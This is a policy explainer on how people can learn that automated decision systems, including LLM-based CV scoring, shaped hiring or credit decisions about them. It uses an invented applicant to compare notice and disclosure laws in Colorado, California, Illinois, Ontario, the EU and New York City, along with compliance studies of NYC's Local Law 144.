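# How people can find out that an AI system shaped a decision about them

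## What there is to find out, and who holds the answer

Employers, lenders and public agencies often use software when they decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit. The software may score an application, rank it against others, recommend an answer, or write a summary for an official to read. Such a program is commonly called an automated decision system, whether or not it uses machine learning. The affected person is the individual the organisation makes a decision about, or anyone harmed by an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or making purchases, with limited supervision. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to decide. The developer is the organisation that built the system or the model inside it, and is called a vendor when it sells the system to deployers.

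Somebody who has lost out on a job or a loan, and wants to do something about it, may need up to four facts:

1. That the deployer used an automated decision system at all.
2. What part the system played: whether it settled the matter, or a person decided with its output in view.
3. Which system it was, down to the product, the developer, the model inside it, the version and the settings.
4. On what grounds the system produced its output: the data that went in, and what in that data raised or lowered the result.

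A person can have one of these without the others. *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), Revealing Reality's focus group study for the UK's data protection regulator, describes a participant, a graduate, who had to pump up a virtual balloon as part of a job application. The graduate must have known that software was involved, but could not tell what the exercise measured, or whether it measured skill at all.

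### One application and the parties behind it

Leila, an invented applicant, applies to a bank for a junior analyst job by uploading her CV to its careers page. The bank screens applications with a product licensed from a vendor. The vendor has no model of its own, so its product sends Leila's CV, the job description and a set of instructions to a large language model (a general-purpose program that reads and writes text), which a third company developed and rents out. The model picks out her qualifications and past jobs and returns a score of 54 out of 100. The bank has set its cut-off at 60, so she is not on the shortlist that the recruiter sees, and she gets a polite two-sentence rejection email.

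The arrangement is realistic. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, several of whom work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describe much the same chain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). In older products, separate components read the CV, turned it into numbers that a computer can compare, and calculated how well it matched the job. A single language model can now do all of that in one step.

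The model developer knows the most about the model but doesn't know what the bank did with the score. It also shares little with the vendor. Under the European Union's AI Act, it must give the vendor a high-level description of the model and how it was developed, while the detailed account of training and design choices goes only to regulators. Yet Punzi and colleagues point out that the vendor is legally responsible for showing that the finished product complies. A contract can require the developer to share more, but the vendor typically has much less bargaining power.

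The vendor knows which model it calls, what instructions it sends, what text went in and what score came out, but it knows little about what happened next. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed the research and regulations on hiring software and concluded that vendors can see little of how their tools perform once a client has set them up. Employers choose the vendor and the configuration, but they cannot inspect the algorithm, and they often receive a summary instead of proper documentation.

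That leaves the recruiter, who is the best witness to the part the system played, since only the recruiter knows whether anybody opened Leila's file. The recruiter may see only a crude result. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on how they played online games, showed some clients two categories, some red, yellow and green, and others five tiers. The same underlying score could therefore carry different weight with different employers.

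For Leila's application, the knowledge divides up roughly like this:

| Party | Was a system used? | What part did it play? | Which system? | On what grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Knows only that the vendor is a customer | Does not know | Knows the model and version, not the vendor's or the bank's settings | Knows how it trained the model, not why Leila fell short at the bank |
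| Vendor | Yes | Knows the score, not what the bank did with it | Knows the product, its instructions and the name of the model | Has the CV, the score and a limited view into the model |
| Bank | Yes | Knows the cut-off it set | Knows the product and its own settings, perhaps not the model | Has the score and perhaps a short summary |
| Recruiter | Yes | Knows whether a person looked | Knows the name on the screen | Sees a number or a colour |
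| Leila | No | No | No | No |

An honest and cooperative employer may still be unable to say which model was used. The bank can name the product, since it pays for it, but it did not choose the language model and might not have noticed if the vendor switched to a newer one. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem with knowledge of risks, which stays with each supplier, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, and does not reach the organisation that uses the system.

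Each company in the chain can also add its own standing instructions to a language model. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that these instructions can significantly change the model's behaviour, and that deployers often don't know what the other companies have added. Two banks using the same product and model might therefore, in effect, be running different systems.

Some employers are unsure of even the first fact. In Clevry's *AI recruitment tools are everywhere. Here's what 382 HR leaders think*, a vendor's survey of human resources staff, 94% used candidate assessments. Of those, 51% had confirmed that AI was involved, and another 34% either suspected it or did not know. The answer can also be lost over time. Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that vendors may not keep old versions of their models, and that employers may not record which settings were in force on a given day. A year later,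 there may be nobody who can say exactly which model and settings produced Leila's score.

### What each fact is good for

Knowing that a system was involved mainly gives the affected person a reason to ask for more details. Her rights can depend on the part the system played. Under European data protection law, several rights apply to solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. Leila probably has those rights if the cut-off removed her before anyone looked at her CV, but she may not if the recruiter read it and agreed with the score.

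Employers often misjudge whether their own recruitment tools make automated decisions. During 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, contacted 37 employers that it thought likely to be using automated recruitment tools. Most considered that their tools fell outside the rules on automated decisions, but the ICO judged that 16 were probably making such decisions, according to the *Introduction* to its report on the exercise. The ICO's *Key findings* adds that many application forms open with fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and reject anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO does not count these rejections as decisions, because the software only enforces a rule and evaluates nothing. Applicants may be unable to tell them apart from rejections based on an automated evaluation.

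The grounds matter most for correcting an error. Suppose the model misread a date on Leila's CV and took five years in her last job for five months. An explanation that she lacked experience would accurately describe the calculation, but it would not reveal the mistake to her. She would need to see the data values the system used. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) counts those values among the evidence people need to contest a decision, along with a limited chance to try out other inputs. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) makes a similar argument about a refused loan applicant, who may fully understand the decision but have no way to show that it was wrong. Both papers argue for more than current practice provides, and a deployer might reply that letting applicants query the model would help some of them to game it. That objection is much weaker against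 showing Leila what the software recorded about her.

The identity of the system matters when someone is trying to prove discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics's records for December 2018 to December 2022, which covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor trained a separate classifier for each client, using the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of success. The classifier scored each applicant's gameplay from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 became "do not recommend". US guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most favoured group's rate as a warning sign if the gap is also statistically significant. Across all positions combined, the system recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the four-fifths threshold.

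When positions were tested separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) shows how an overall average can hide such differences, using a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. A rejected applicant who knows only the vendor's name could therefore be given overall figures that are accurate and reassuring but irrelevant to her case, so she needs to know which model scored her. Someone rejected by several employers in a row needs to know this too, because 42 of the pymetrics models screened applicants for more than one company, and the same model may be behind several of the rejections. The data predate the spread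 of language models in hiring and come from a single vendor that agreed to share them, so how well the rates apply to Leila's kind of screening is unknown.

A claimant must also decide whom to sue. Employment discrimination law developed around employers who ran the whole hiring process themselves. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that in a chain like Leila's, the party with the legal duty to put things right often lacks the technical means to do so. In her case, the bank cannot alter the model, while the vendor has no control over the bank's cut-off. A CV reader and a ranking method that each seem fair on their own may also produce a biased result together. One issue in the US lawsuit against the software company Workday is whether a vendor can itself be liable, but even if it can, a claimant will struggle to sue a vendor they cannot name.

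### Having to suspect it first

Most of the rights that could reveal these facts depend on the affected person making a request, filing a complaint or suing. To do that, she has to suspect that an automated system was involved, which is what she is trying to find out. Leila has only a two-sentence email, so she has no particular reason to ask the bank about software and no way of knowing that the vendor exists.

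Revealing Reality held focus groups with 33 UK job seekers. Most thought that automated decisions were already common in recruitment, but none could recall seeing any information about them while applying. Some guessed that a decision had been automated because the rejection came quickly or because they received identical emails for many different jobs. The researchers wanted one group to consist of people with bad experiences of automated decisions, but had trouble filling it because no one was certain of having had any.

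Employers do publish some information, but an applicant would have to know to look for it. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* describes an employer whose privacy policy said only that screening "may be automated", without naming the tool or explaining how it worked. Another employer had an online form for requesting human review, but the link was in a privacy notice that the employer never pointed candidates to during recruitment. Employers almost always told the regulator that rejected candidates rarely query a decision. The regulator did not speculate about why. Candidates may be content with the decisions or may not know there is anything to query, and the low number of queries doesn't show which.

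Asking does not always help, either. An employer that believes its recruiters make the decisions will tell Leila so, even if it is wrong. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many employers using these tools are likely relying on solely automated decisions.

It is hard to say how many people are in Leila's position, because the surveys disagree widely. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 73% of employers reported using AI in hiring decisions, and 65% said that it rejects candidates before any human review. CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, a report on the same survey, adds that 51% use AI to flag "risky" applicants, such as people who change jobs often or have gaps in their careers. In Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go*, only 39% of North American employers in a benchmark study use AI to screen,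 match or rank applications. Over the previous two years, most participants had told the same researchers that they did not screen with AI at all, and the number who said they did jumped once the question named specific kinds of tool. Some of the disagreement is evidently about what counts as AI.

Applicants report less AI screening than employers do. In October, *Should HR remain discreet when using AI in hiring decisions?* (Tilo, 2026) covered a poll of 1,000 US job seekers by the recruitment software company iCIMS. In the poll, 44% said they had never encountered AI screening in their search that year, while 32% said they had encountered it several times or in most applications. iCIMS concludes that most candidates still encounter AI in hiring only occasionally. That may be right, since employers tend to use these tools only for some roles. But job seekers can report only the screening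 they notice, so Leila would have answered "never".

Public awareness is even lower for loans and benefits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. Only 24% had heard of AI that assesses how likely a person is to repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, although both were already in use. But 93% had heard of driverless cars, which were not yet part of most people's lives. In a smaller 2026 survey commissioned by the automation company Appian, three-quarters of 1,000 UK adults could not name any current use of AI by government, according to Government Transformation's *Majority of UK adults unaware of how government uses AI, research finds*.

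## Notices that an automated system is in use

A notice requirement makes deployers tell people that an automated system is in use, without waiting for them to suspect it. Legislators who impose one must decide which tools it covers, how much a tool must influence a decision before the requirement applies, when and where the notice appears, what it contains, and who takes action against deployers that don't give notice.

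Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a short notice before a decision and a fuller disclosure after a refusal. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. According to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the legislature replaced the older law's duties to manage risks and assess impacts with notices, explanations and a right to human review.

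### What Colorado requires

The law covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. It doesn't have to involve machine learning, but calculators, databases, spell-checkers and simple spreadsheets are exempt. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, or essential government services and benefits. The output must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

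A deployer whose tool meets all these conditions must give clear and conspicuous notice before using it. A public posting is enough if people can easily reach it where they deal with the deployer, for instance through a link beside an application form. The deployer must state in the posting that it uses a covered system and explain how to get more information, but it doesn't have to name the product.

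If the decision goes against the person, the deployer must send them a disclosure within 30 days. Worse terms can also count as an adverse outcome if they are bad enough to limit the person's access to the job, home or service. The disclosure must describe the decision and the system's role in it, explain the person's rights, and give simple instructions for requesting more information. On request, the person can get the system's name, version number and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used.

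The statute therefore covers the first three of Leila's four facts, but it does not expressly require the deployer to give the fourth, the grounds. Any duty to state reasons comes from the attorney general, who must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a draft on 11 August, then a revised draft, and a public hearing on 26 October. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would make deployers state the principal reasons for the outcome "with specificity". Deployers could meet this requirement by citing "credit score and length of employment", but not by referring to internal policies. If a score contributed to the refusal, the deployer would have to disclose the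 score.

### Leila's application, day by day

Suppose Leila lives in Colorado and the bank turns her down early in 2027. The timetable below combines the statute's 30-day limit with the response times in the August draft. It assumes the bank takes the full time allowed and Leila always replies the same day.

| Day | What happens | What Leila can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | She uploads her CV on a page with a link to the bank's notice | That the bank uses an automated system, if she opens the link |
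| 0 | The product scores her 54 and the cut-off of 60 removes her | Nothing |
| 3 | The two-sentence rejection email arrives | That she did not get the job |
| 30 | The bank sends its disclosure | The system's role, her score and the main reasons |
| 30 | She follows the link in the disclosure | The product's name, version and developer, and the named sources of its data |
| 75 | The bank answers her request for her data | What the software recorded about her |
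| 85 | The bank confirms that it has her request for correction and human review | How it will handle the request |
| 120 | The bank reports the result of the review | Whether the decision stands, and why |

If the model misread the date on Leila's CV, a disclosure on day 30 that attributes the decision to her short experience might already make her suspicious. On day 75 she would see that the software recorded five months of experience, and she could have the date corrected. She could not demand a correction to her score of 54, because the statute exempts opinions, predictions and scores. But under the draft, the bank would have to repeat its decision process with the right date.

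By day 120 somebody else may have the job. The draft would require the bank to suspend the refusal during the review "where possible", which may not help much when there is only one vacancy. The bank would also have to give Leila a human review only as far as is commercially reasonable. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable when the refusal is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. For a junior analyst job, the bank could argue that a review is unreasonable based on its cost, the bank's capacity and the harm to Leila, but it would need specific evidence.

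Leila would probably learn the name of the vendor's product, but she might not learn which language model it uses. The August draft would require a company that builds a covered product on another developer's covered system, such as a language model, to collect that developer's documentation and pass it on to its customers. The bank would therefore receive the documentation, but nothing in the draft clearly entitles Leila to it.

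### How much influence counts

In that timetable, the software removed Leila before anyone saw her CV. If the recruiter had read it with the 54 in view and agreed, the bank's duties would depend on what "materially influence" means. The Colorado Department of Law proposed two readings of the phrase in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public to choose between them.

Under the broader reading, the law covers an output even when other factors mattered more, unless its effect on the outcome was trivial or incidental. Under the narrower reading, the law does not cover an output that was not a "substantial factor", for example because the recruiter relied much more heavily on other information.

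Both readings presume that a score was a material influence if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker looked at it before deciding (or used it to screen what they saw), and the outcome agrees with it. The deployer can rebut this presumption. Under the narrower reading, the deployer would need to show that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the same outcome, understood the subject, and had authority to decide differently.

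The department chose the narrower reading for its revised draft of 6 October, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, welcomes that choice but criticizes the presumption. The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same answer as the software for independent reasons, so Crenshaw argues that the test confuses correlation with causation and gives employers less reason to have humans review decisions.

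Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. But only the bank can know what the recruiter read, and in what order, so it makes sense to require the bank to produce the evidence. The bigger problem is that the bank also decides privately whether it has rebutted the presumption. If it concludes that the recruiter's reading of the CV outweighed the score, it sends no disclosure, and Leila has nothing to dispute. The UK regulator's findings about employers give reason to doubt that such judgments will be reliable.

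The Chamber also wants the department to confirm that the law does not cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as if-then cut-off rules. That exemption is reasonable for a question about the right to work. It would be harder to justify for the bank's cut-off of 60, because the score comes from a language model's assessment of Leila.

### What falls outside the law

The law's definitions exempt some tools that can cause an application to be rejected, including those that people use "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. If the bank's product wrote a paragraph about each candidate instead of a score, and the paragraph gave Leila five months' experience, the recruiter might reject her because of it and the bank might not have to give her notice. However, another part of the law withholds the exemption from summarising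 systems that also produce an influential inference, and the Colorado Department of Law proposed to define an inference as including any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". Calling Leila inexperienced might count as an inference, but getting her dates wrong probably would not.

General chatbots are exempt if nobody has marketed, configured or intended them for important decisions about people and their terms of use forbid that use. If a bank's recruiter pastes a CV into one and asks whether the candidate is worth an interview, the exemption may not protect the bank, because it covers only tools that no "person" intends for such a decision, and the recruiter does. But the bank can hardly give notice if it doesn't know what the recruiter is doing.

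Fraud prevention, including identity checks, is also exempt. Someone who cannot open an account because software flags their documents as suspicious may therefore get no notice under this law. The legislature had an obvious reason, since a detailed explanation would help fraudsters, but the exemption also leaves honest customers uninformed when the software flags them by mistake. Many healthcare organisations and insurers also fall under separate, lighter or sector-specific rules.

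Even where the law applies, a deployer may withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the person that it has done so, so she at least knows that something is missing. How much businesses will treat as secret is still in dispute. Crenshaw argues that people could use scores to work out how a model operates, and wants deployers to disclose only the categories of data behind them. Leila would then learn that the system used her "employment history", but she would not see the five months.

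A deployer must also name the system, its developer and its data sources, but only "to the extent" that the developer has supplied the information. The developer must supply it only for products sold or configured for such decisions. The Colorado Department of Law tried to narrow this gap with its August draft, under which a deployer would be in breach if it could not explain how the system influenced the decision. The deployer would also have to name each source of data, including the original source behind a data broker. The October draft went further by presuming that deployers know where their vendors' data comes from. The Chamber calls this unworkable for companies with long supply chains and wants deployers to have to name only categories of source. But the statute lists "types, categories, and sources" separately, which suggests that the legislature meant "sources" to require more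 than categories.

Consumer groups think the drafts are still too weak. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, told the October hearing that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

If Leila hears nothing, she can't tell whether the bank used no software, used an exempt tool, decided that the score didn't matter, or broke the law.

### Who can enforce it, and xAI's lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's notice duties. Leila can complain, but she cannot sue the bank for failing to send a disclosure. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give the bank 60 days to fix a violation before acting, unless the violation cannot be fixed or was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. With so few staff, the department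 will depend heavily on complaints, and people who never received a notice are unlikely to complain.

The disclosure can still be useful in court, because an applicant who has the developer's name knows of a second possible defendant. Colorado's existing discrimination law continues to apply, and the new act confirms that deployers and developers can both be liable under that law, each according to its share of the fault.

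At first there may be no enforcement. In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, challenged the 2024 law in federal court. The attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement, and the court made that agreement an order. The order, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. It bars the attorney general from bringing a case or opening an investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. So if the bank ignored its duties while the order was in force, the attorney general could not pursue that violation later. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the case was continuing and enforcement was still suspended.

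Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups complained at the hearing about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws. The attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber notes that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months after the rules are final. Its complaint about late rules is fair, because a company cannot easily build a disclosure process around requirements it may see only weeks before they apply.

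### Different triggers elsewhere

Other jurisdictions have made different choices about when the duty arises and how much the first notice contains.

| Law | Applies from | What triggers the notice | What the first notice contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 2027 | An output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | That the deployer uses a covered system, and how to learn more |
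| California, privacy regulations | January 2027 | A system replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | How the system works, the data and output involved, any human role, and the person's rights |
| Illinois, Human Rights Act | January 2026 | An employer uses AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or similar decisions | That the employer uses AI for these purposes |
| Ontario, Employment Standards Act | January 2026 | An employer with 25 or more staff uses AI to screen, assess or select applicants | A statement in the public job posting |
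| EU, AI Act, Article 26 | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | A system on the act's high-risk list makes decisions about people or assists with them | That the person is subject to the system |

California's notice requirement is the most demanding but applies the most narrowly. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's rules with Colorado's. A business avoids California's rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it and any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If the recruiter read Leila's CV properly, she would get no notice in California, while in Colorado the bank would start from the presumption that it owed her one. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) calls Colorado's threshold "significantly lower" and has asked for rules that bring it closer to California's. California's test resembles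 Europe's "solely automated" condition and gives businesses the same incentive to put a person somewhere in the process.

California's rules also apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's rules have no such minimum and cover non-profits.

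When California requires a business to notify an applicant, the business must do so by the time it collects the applicant's data. The notice must explain which kinds of personal information affect the system's output, how the business uses the output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, and what happens to people who opt out. The applicant can later ask for the output and an explanation of how the system produced it. The right to opt out has exceptions. Zweifel-Keegan notes that one covers hiring tools that solely assess a person's ability to do the job, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. The bank would probably say its CV scoring qualifies.

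Ontario's rule, by contrast, requires covered employers to disclose AI screening regardless of how much weight they give the result, so Leila would see the statement whether or not a recruiter read her CV. But the statement need not identify the tool, describe its role or offer her anything to request, and an employer that fills a job without a public posting does not have to provide the statement.

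Illinois also requires notice in a broad range of cases, and it treats failure to give notice as a civil rights violation. A person who wasn't notified can file a complaint with the state's Department of Human Rights and eventually go to court, which nobody can do under Colorado's notice law. The Illinois statute requires notice to an "employee", so whether applicants must be notified depends on how the department's rules extend it. An early draft of those rules covered applicants and would have required employers to name the product and its developer from the start.

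The EU's notice requirement covers high-risk systems even if they only assist a human decision-maker. Recruitment software that analyses or filters applications is listed as high-risk. A developer can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it has no material influence on decisions, but not if the system profiles individuals, as CV scoring does. Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay these duties, so an applicant in Paris or Warsaw will have to wait longer for notice than one in Denver.

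### The case against broad notices

The more systems a notice law covers, the more notices people receive about software that makes little difference to them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 7 in October 2025 partly for this reason. The bill would have required employers to give workers written notice before using automated systems in decisions about their jobs, and to tell applicants when they used such systems in hiring. It would also have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. Newsom agreed that such systems can harm workers, but objected that the notice requirement was unfocused because it covered even the most innocuous tools and didn't directly address misuse. He also thought the bill's restrictions on using the systems were too broad, and cited the state's new privacy regulations as a reason to wait.

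That objection is partly convincing. If nearly every employer posts the same sentence about AI, it no longer helps applicants tell employers apart, and people will stop reading it. The job seekers in the UK focus groups recalled no such information, so one more link on a careers page may not change much.

The privacy regulations are a poor substitute, though, because they do not apply when a human is properly involved, and many workplace systems advise a manager who then decides. A legislature could exempt trivial tools and still cover those systems. Colorado has tried this, but its approach leaves each deployer to judge how much its own software mattered. California's legislature addressed the subject again in SB 947, which it sent to Governor Newsom in August 2026. Workers there would need to check whether he signed it before relying on it.

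Broad and narrow notices can also be combined. Most applicants may ignore a one-sentence notice in a job posting, but it costs the employer almost nothing. A detailed disclosure can then go only to people who have been refused and have a reason to read it. Colorado's law requires both notices, but both depend on the same test of how much the system influenced the decision, so if the bank decides that Leila's score did not matter enough, she gets neither.

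## New York City's hiring notices in practice

New York City has required notices about hiring software for longer than any of the places compared above, so there is more evidence of how the requirement works. *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in January 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023.

### What the law requires

An employer may screen applicants with a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results in the careers section of its website, along with the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify applicants who live in the city and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

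The bias audit compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group to get an "impact ratio". If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the women's ratio is 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Leila's bank has its cut-off at 60, so an audit of its product might split applicants at a score the bank doesn't use. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although discrimination law still applies.

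The employer can give notice on its careers page, in the job posting, or by email or post. A careers-page notice can be general, and once it has been up for ten business days the employer can screen new applicants immediately. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The notice does not have to name the product, although Connecticut will require that from October 2027. However, in its guidance the department asks anyone who complains to give the "name and type" of the tool.

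The statute covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the result "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The department's rules narrow this to three situations:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

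Two employers with identical software can have different duties, depending on how they use its scores. The law applies if the bank's cut-off removes Leila before anyone reads her CV, but not if the recruiter gives her score and her work experience equal weight.

### The search of 391 employers

The main early evidence comes from *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute. In October and November 2023, 155 students looked for the required documents as a job seeker might. They checked 391 employers, mostly ones that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. After an hour of training, they spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

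The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among the 391 employers, and only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers with openings in New York at the time did hardly better, with 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

The students found the search difficult, slow and frustrating. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report. Employers had put the documents in website footers, careers FAQs, drop-down menus and PDFs, often among diversity statements, financial audits and pay audits. Only 31% of the documents that students flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports.

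Some apparent notices only stated that the employer did not use automated hiring tools, or did not rely on them alone. Not relying on a tool alone does not exempt an employer from the law, because the tool's score can still outweigh every other factor. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

The students didn't apply for the jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers also had Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, email the employers to check for anything the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them and two supplied audit reports. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

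### Null compliance

These figures don't show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, as in Colorado. New York's law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge that decision. When a document is missing, nobody outside the company can tell whether the law required it, an uncertainty the researchers call "null compliance."

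They list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The last column below applies the law's text to each one.

| Possible reason | Does the employer use a tool? | Is it breaking the law? |
|---|---|---|
| It has no such tool | No | No |
| It doesn't know about the law | Yes | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Yes | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes | Yes, because the audit must come before use |
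| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes | Yes |
| It gives notice by email or post | Yes | No, if the audit summary is on its website |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Yes | Probably, because website postings must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Some evidence suggests that employers keep unfavourable audits private. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports collected for the study, only nine were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. But in a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below it. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching.

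Employers have a plausible motive for withholding bad audit results. The maximum fine for a continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The researchers could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, and the employer that removed its report may have stopped using the tool in New York. Still, the published ratios may not be typical of the tools in use.

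The researchers' main proposal is to define covered tools by what they do, so that any system that turned applicants' data into a score or ranking would count, however much weight the employer said it gave the result. A missing notice would then be much better evidence that the employer either had no such tool or was breaking the law. But employers would lose one reason to rely less on the software. The researchers also credit the existing law with making some employers examine what their tools do and whether they need them.

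### A longer search

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every bias audit that employers, vendors and auditors published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so the six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking through employers' and auditors' websites, using search engines, and comparing their list with those of other researchers. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits.

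These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. The gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because such software doesn't always score applicants and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the old results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly. Someone who begins to suspect discrimination a year or two after being rejected may therefore find only figures about later applicants.

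The surviving audits can be poor evidence about a particular employer. Gerchick and colleagues criticise them for missing demographic data, unclear pooling of data and questionable use of "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real results. The researchers show that accounting for the missing demographic data could often put the tools below the four-fifths threshold. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advanced, a ratio of 0.8. Suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women who failed to advance. The women's true rate would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would fall to 0.67.

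The rules let employers that use the same tool share an audit, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs, provided each contributes its own data or has never used the tool before. As with the pymetrics figures, a good average across the pooled data can hide a bad result at one employer.

Even so, an audit report may help an applicant identify the system. The reports in the 2024 study typically named the vendor, which the notice doesn't have to do.

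### The Comptroller's audit of the city

A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, concluded that the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 was ineffective.

The department had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality, data and methods of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, and how companies posted the results.

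The department took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all 32 companies had already published an audit. The 17 potential violations are therefore evidence of mistakes by employers that had at least partly complied, and can't be used to judge the far larger number that published no audit.

Enforcement relied mainly on complaints, but the department received very few. The auditors tested how complaints were handled by calling 311, the city's general information and complaints line. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. 311 staff often sent callers to other agencies, and told one to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had not investigated why complaints were so rare. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department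 never checked whether 311 was passing on complaints about the law.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, and more thorough reviews, including demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why complaints were rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified.

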